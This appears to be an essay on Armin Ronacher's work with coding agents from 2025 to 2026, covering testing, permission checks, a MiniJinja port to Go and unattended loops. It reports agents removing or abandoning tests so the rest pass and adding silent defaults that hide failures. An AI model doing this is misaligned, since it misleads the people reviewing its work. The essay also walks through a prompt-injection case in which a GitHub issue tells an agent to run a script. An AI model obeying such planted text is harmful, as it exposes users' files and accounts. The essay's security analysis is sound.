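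He committed the work to a separate branch, noting in the commit message that it did not quite work, and tried to salvage it. He compared the branch with the main code to find where the slop began. Then he gave Claude much more exact instructions, asking for a package of test utilities, one function that sets up an in-memory database and removes it afterwards, and a database that the tests share so that they don't repeat the migrations. He thought the next version was no better. He had run over his hour and a half, so he stopped without showing viewers the cached Go tests.

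At the end, Ronacher advised, "Don't set up tests initially with Claude." He assumed that most programmers write horrible tests and that the model had learned from them. Moments later he gave a different explanation: he should have built a solid system for transactions before starting on tests. The second explanation seems better. Claude had to redesign the database code and invent a test setup at the same time, from a vague request, and a programmer who had never seen Django might have struggled too. The advice may still be sound, since Ronacher had presumably seen Claude write plenty of other tests, but this attempt is weak evidence for it.

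He promised to set up the tests properly and show the result in another stream, a video or a post. At the end of July he reported a different experiment, in which Claude skipped tests during development and wrote them at the end from an elaborate prompt. These tests were not consistently better than the ones Claude wrote by default, which he was still not satisfied with. He seems to have stopped working on the message board. He had put its code on GitHub during the stream, mainly so that viewers could copy his version of shoreman. *mitsuhiko repositories*, Good First Issue's August 2026 index of his public projects, lists "a vibe coded bulletin board for a screencast" with a last commit dated 14 July 2025.

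## How viewers responded to the talk, and what Ronacher said later

Few people wrote about the talk, and those who did mostly liked it. In his post of 29 June, Willison listed six tips from it: turning off the permission checks, using scripts or Makefile commands instead of MCP, combining the logs, giving side tasks to Gemini CLI, building tools with very clear error messages, and letting Claude work in a signed-in browser. He left out the advice on programming languages, though earlier that month he had mentioned Ronacher's good results with Go.

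Kyle Howells summarized the recording chapter by chapter. He mainly concluded that Claude Code had become reliable enough to change how people use it, which matched his own recent experience. On 4 July the blogger x-way reprinted Willison's list and added links to Ronacher's written recommendations and a copy of the slides.

Three posts are very little evidence, especially as one largely copies another. People who stopped watching the talk early, or tried the advice without success, had little reason to write about it. Also, Willison already liked Ronacher's work with agents. His page of posts about Ronacher (Willison, 2026) includes one from 21 June 2025 praising sloppy-xml-py, a small Python library that Ronacher had Claude write. It had about 1,100 lines of parser and 1,000 lines of tests, and Willison said he would be proud to have written it. Ronacher called it a curious side project.

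Another post on that page, from 12 June, links the MiniJinja recording to two pull requests, numbers 804 and 805, and describes the issues as medium complexity. The pull requests are the best place to start for anyone who wants to judge the code from the first video.

A much larger discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, was about Ronacher's blog post *Agentic Coding Recommendations* rather than the talk. The thread, which has 196 comments, began on 12 June, more than two weeks before the recording went up. Some commenters disagreed with Ronacher about languages. One trusted agents more with Rust than with Python, because Rust's tools catch more mistakes without running the code. Another, who had used GitHub's Copilot with models older than Sonnet 4 on a large Go project, found it abysmal at everything except tests, which is nearly the reverse of Ronacher's experience.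 Others described agents that alternated between two broken states, or removed tests to make the rest pass. Several were pleased that fast tools, clear errors and simple code help human programmers too.

### The argument over permission checks

Willison hesitated over only one of the six tips, running Claude Code without permission checks. He wrote that he hadn't "been brave enough" to do it, and planned to try it inside a Docker container so that nothing too bad could happen. Howells does not mention the option.

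Ronacher argues for skipping the checks because they would keep him at the screen and he had seen few accidents. In June he recommended Docker only as an option, adding that the agent worked surprisingly well without it for someone who could watch it a bit. In the July stream, *Agentic Coding with Claude Code*, he concedes that giving the agent access to everything on the system "could be a terrible idea", but adds that Claude Code seems to do really well. His habits don't quite match these caveats, since he did not use Docker on the stream and often wasn't watching the agent on other days.

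A lack of accidents is also weak evidence of safety from attacks, because Ronacher could work with the checks off for months without anyone trying an attack on him. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. Suppose Ronacher asks Claude to fix an issue on GitHub, and a stranger has added an instruction to the issue for coding agents to download and run a script first. The issue enters the same context as Ronacher's request, and the model may follow both. Claude Code would normally ask before running the script, and he could refuse, but with the checks off, the script would run with his access to his files and accounts.

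Willison's container would help with part of this by keeping the script away from files outside it. The script could still read the project and any access tokens inside, and send them elsewhere unless he had also restricted the network. A container offers even less protection when Claude uses a browser in which the user has signed in. Willison tried Playwright's MCP server on 1 July because of the talk, and noted that users can sign in to websites so that Claude can act on their behalf. Claude may then read pages that strangers wrote while it has access to the user's accounts. The checks are not a complete defence either, because someone who has approved forty harmless commands will probably approve the next one without reading it.

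Ronacher soon found another drawback to turning the checks off. Claude Code offers "hooks", user-written scripts that run at set moments and can block an action. By the end of July 2025, he reported that hooks could not block actions in yolo mode. He had wanted Claude to run Python through uv, a tool that manages Python projects, so he instead put a fake `python` command in front of the real one. It prints a reminder to use uv and exits with an error. This corrects an agent that picks the wrong command by default, but it would not stop one that was following hostile instructions, because the real program is still on the machine.

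Ronacher continued to let agents run unattended in 2026, including overnight, so he cannot have been approving each command. In February he mentioned that his company was building a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, and that an agent had written a network driver for it. He did not say whether he did his own coding inside it.

In September 2026, after a series of break-ins by OpenAI's agents, Ronacher (2026) wrote in *P(doom)* that OpenAI and Anthropic operate at such a scale that they can apparently not know what their systems are doing. He found it preposterous that people shrugged off crimes by OpenAI's agents. He doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, but thinks it may do massive damage and make a lot of ordinary work more expensive. He criticizes the companies and regulators, and doesn't discuss how much access programmers should give agents on their own machines.

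### What he dropped and kept in 2025

On 30 July 2025, Ronacher described the techniques he had tried and mostly abandoned. Many were slash commands, which are saved prompts that a user calls up by a short name. One fetched a bug report from GitHub and added context, but it worked no better than pasting in the report's address and saying how he would fix the bug. Another wrote commit messages that never matched his style. He estimated that by then 95% of his workflow was just talking to the machine and giving it more context.

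He also revised his advice on sub-agents. In the talk, he presented them as a way to keep the main context clean. A month later, he was getting good results from them only for investigation. Jobs that mixed reading with writing ended in chaos when several ran at once, and starting a new session often worked better.

Ronacher's new rule was to automate only things he had already done a few times. He would then have the agent do the task three times and judge whether he would accept each result. Three runs are a crude test, but more testing than he reports for most of his June advice. He had noticed that automation made it easier to stop thinking about the work, and that he tended to overestimate agents over time.

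MCP was a partial exception to this retreat. In August, Ronacher proposed a server with a single tool, and on the 11th of that month he gave a talk in London titled *Ubertool MCPs*. He returned to the subject in October with *What is Codemode* (Ronacher, 2026), on whether agents need more than a command line.

In a late September 2025 post, Ronacher wrote that AI had written more than 90% of an infrastructure component at his new company. He still read the code, and an example Willison quotes from the post shows why. Ronacher had asked for a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a client may make. The agent's version worked, but it made poor choices about storage and had no jitter, the small random delays that keep many clients from retrying at the same moment. Someone testing it alone would probably not have noticed these problems.

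In November he described a technique he calls reinforcement. Whenever an agent runs a tool, the program can add a reminder to the tool's output, for instance about the overall goal or a background change. The "services already running" message in the July stream was a simple example. He found testing the hardest part of building agents, and none of the testing products he had tried convinced him.

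At the end of the year, Ronacher (2025) wrote that he was "doubling down" on code generation and on tools that agents call from scripts. He still considered the approach introduced by Claude Code to be the state of the art, but he now also used Amp, a commercial agent, and Pi, an open-source one whose development he has since joined. He ran all three from the command line, and was puzzled that terminal programs had made such a strong comeback. In June he had expected background agents to win eventually.

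### MiniJinja in Go, January 2026

Ronacher's best later result with an unattended agent was the port of MiniJinja from Rust to Go. He had tried it in the summer of 2025 but did not have enough time. On 13 January 2026 he tried again with the agent Pi, dictating his instructions. The port took 45 minutes of his own attention. Ronacher also counts about three hours in which he watched the agent work and another seven in which it worked alone.

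Ronacher began by asking the agent how they could check a port of MiniJinja to Go. They decided to reuse MiniJinja's snapshot tests, which compare a template's output with a stored copy. The agent then built the code that splits a template into symbols, followed by the code that works out its structure and the code that produces the text. Each missing feature made at least one test fail, so the agent always had a specific problem to work on.

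The agent changed the design rather than translating the code line by line. The Rust version turns a template into a list of simple instructions and runs them, while the Go version works directly from the template's structure. Ronacher had not asked for this change, but he let the agent continue because the Go version behaved the same way and the new design suited Go better.

Ronacher objected to some of the ways the agent made tests pass. MiniJinja has tests for templates that must produce an error, and the agent abandoned all of them because the Go error messages could not match the Rust ones exactly. He had it accept approximate matches instead. The agent also proposed changing how the engine escapes HTML, the step that stops a visitor's text from running as part of the page. He thinks that without these corrections the agent might have finished only by going down "problematic paths".

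When he wanted to go to bed, he switched from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, queued a few prompts to keep going until every test passed, and let it run through compaction, which he had treated as a defeat in the 2025 talk. Compaction was presumably less risky here because the tests were on disk, so if a summary left out which features were missing, the agent could run the tests to find out. Earlier in the session he had used Pi's branching feature, which goes back to an earlier point and adds a summary of the work since then. He liked being able to see that summary.

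A commenter on Lobsters, another programming forum, worried that an agent with the full test suite might write code that passes the tests but does little else. The commenter suggested withholding some tests from the agent, as researchers do when they train models. Someone replied that agents rarely seem to cheat on tests. The suggestion still seems good, given that this agent had tried to abandon a whole group of tests.

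Ronacher concluded that a good test suite might be worth more than the code. Tests also help explain the contrast with the message board in July, where Claude had none to work from and failed to set up good ones.

### Review and friction

The port took little of Ronacher's time partly because he could tell whether it worked without reading everything closely. But in *Agent Psychosis*, a January 2026 post that the blogger Jim Nielsen quotes, he complains that other people can prompt for a change in a minute, while an honest review takes many times longer. By May, people were filing bug reports for Pi that a model had reworded, and these included confident, often wrong guesses about the cause. He asked them to report only what they ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

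In *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026) extended the complaint to whole teams. Ronacher gave the talk in London in April with Cristina Poncela Cubeiro, then his colleague at Earendil. With agents, each engineer produces more code but can't review more of it. Marketing staff and chief executives can now submit code too, and the engineers remain responsible for all of it. Ronacher described finding code that had failed in production and realising that he had committed it himself with an agent's help.

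The title marks a change of emphasis. In December, Ronacher had used "friction" to mean the laborious parts of programming he was glad to lose, such as digging through debug logs. In April he still wanted to lose those, but he wanted more friction around decisions that need a person's judgement.

His main example is a service that cannot read its configuration file. An agent may work around this by adding default settings so that the service can continue. Two hours later, somebody discovers that the service has been writing incorrect records to the database. Ronacher would rather the service failed to start. He had already preferred tools that crash to tools that hang, but that was to keep the agent moving, whereas here he wants to protect the data.

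Poncela Cubeiro had found that agents do better with libraries than with products. A library usually solves one defined problem, while a page in a product may depend on permissions, billing and experimental features. An agent can therefore make a change that is sensible in one file but conflicts with the rest. The MiniJinja recording and the message board fit this pattern, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to be a good test of it.

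Earendil had turned some of the 2025 advice into automatic checks. Ronacher used to recommend long, descriptive function names, and the company now requires unique ones, so that a search finds only the right function. He also used to recommend plain SQL, which the slides of *The Friction Is Your Judgment* still allow, but only inside one layer of the program, so that an agent doesn't miss a query elsewhere. Another rule bans code that catches every possible error.

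Ronacher's team had also written a review extension for Pi. It sends mechanical bugs and clear rule violations back to the agent, and lists other changes for a person to consider, including new dependencies, database migrations and changes to access rules. A migration that looks harmless in the code may lock a large table in production. In 2025 he had advised keeping access rules close to the code they protect, and now he also wanted a person to look at any change to them. The warnings do not block anything, so a hurried reviewer can ignore them. They also appear after the agent has run its commands, so they cannot replace the permission checks he had turned off.

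### Unattended loops, June to September 2026

Two months later, *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) discussed a more hands-off way of working. When an agent reports that it is done, another program can send it back to work, start a fresh session or pass the task to a different machine. Ronacher says he has not had much success with this for code he cares deeply about. He wants to be able to explain how his software works without asking a model first.

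Ronacher complains that unattended models write code that is too defensive. Suppose a program sometimes finds a broken record in its own files. A model tends to add code to handle the broken record, whereas Ronacher would change the program so that it cannot write one. If a model running in a loop adds another such defence each time, the code becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust.

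He even thought that Claude Code was producing worse code in June 2026 than it had the previous autumn, because it now worked for thirty minutes or more without interruption. A year earlier, he had recorded a half-hour run of this kind to show how well Claude could do. His standard may have risen with his experience, and he gives no measurements, but he no longer treats the length of an unattended run as an achievement in itself.

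He makes exceptions for porting code, performance experiments, security scans and research. In these cases the agent either transforms existing code or produces something nobody has to maintain. His own example is the Go port.

Newer models still needed forgiving tools. In July, Willison reported Ronacher's finding that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when calling Pi's editing tool, which older Claude models had not done. Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. Ronacher suspected that Anthropic had trained the newer models so heavily on Claude Code's tools that they had become worse at using other tools.

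In June 2025, Ronacher presented the choice of language as one of the main things that determined how well an agent worked. In *Fast and Hard Code*, a post from August 2026, he wrote that models make that choice "much less consequential". People who would once have avoided Rust or Zig, a low-level language, were now using them because they wanted fast programs. He did not withdraw his recommendation of Go.

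In his September piece *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) described his most extreme attempt at letting an agent work unattended. He let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, run a "software factory" over a weekend. It chose its own way of working, kept its own notes and started sub-agents. The goal was a version of Python with different rules for variables and with virtual threads, which let a program run very many tasks at once. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, he had "absolutely nothing of value" and had not learned how to run a better factory.

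Astra's code was also strange. It often edited files through dense Python scripts instead of the editing tool, so Ronacher could hardly follow the changes as they happened. The tests it saved were cramped in the same way. Elsewhere it selected functions by number, so a reader would have to look up what number six in a list was. Its task names started as 1, 2 and 3 and eventually reached "8b2c2b3". Ronacher suspects that OpenAI's training rewards finishing long tasks and saving tokens but does little to punish bad code. Two of the cramped tests used 10% fewer tokens than properly formatted versions, though that does not show why Astra wrote them that way.

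This was one attempt at an unusually hard and open-ended task, so the failure is weak evidence of how Astra would do with a port like MiniJinja's. But Ronacher saw the same habits when he used the model for ordinary programming. He was much happier with it when he had it work out how his robot vacuum operated, which left him with no code to maintain.
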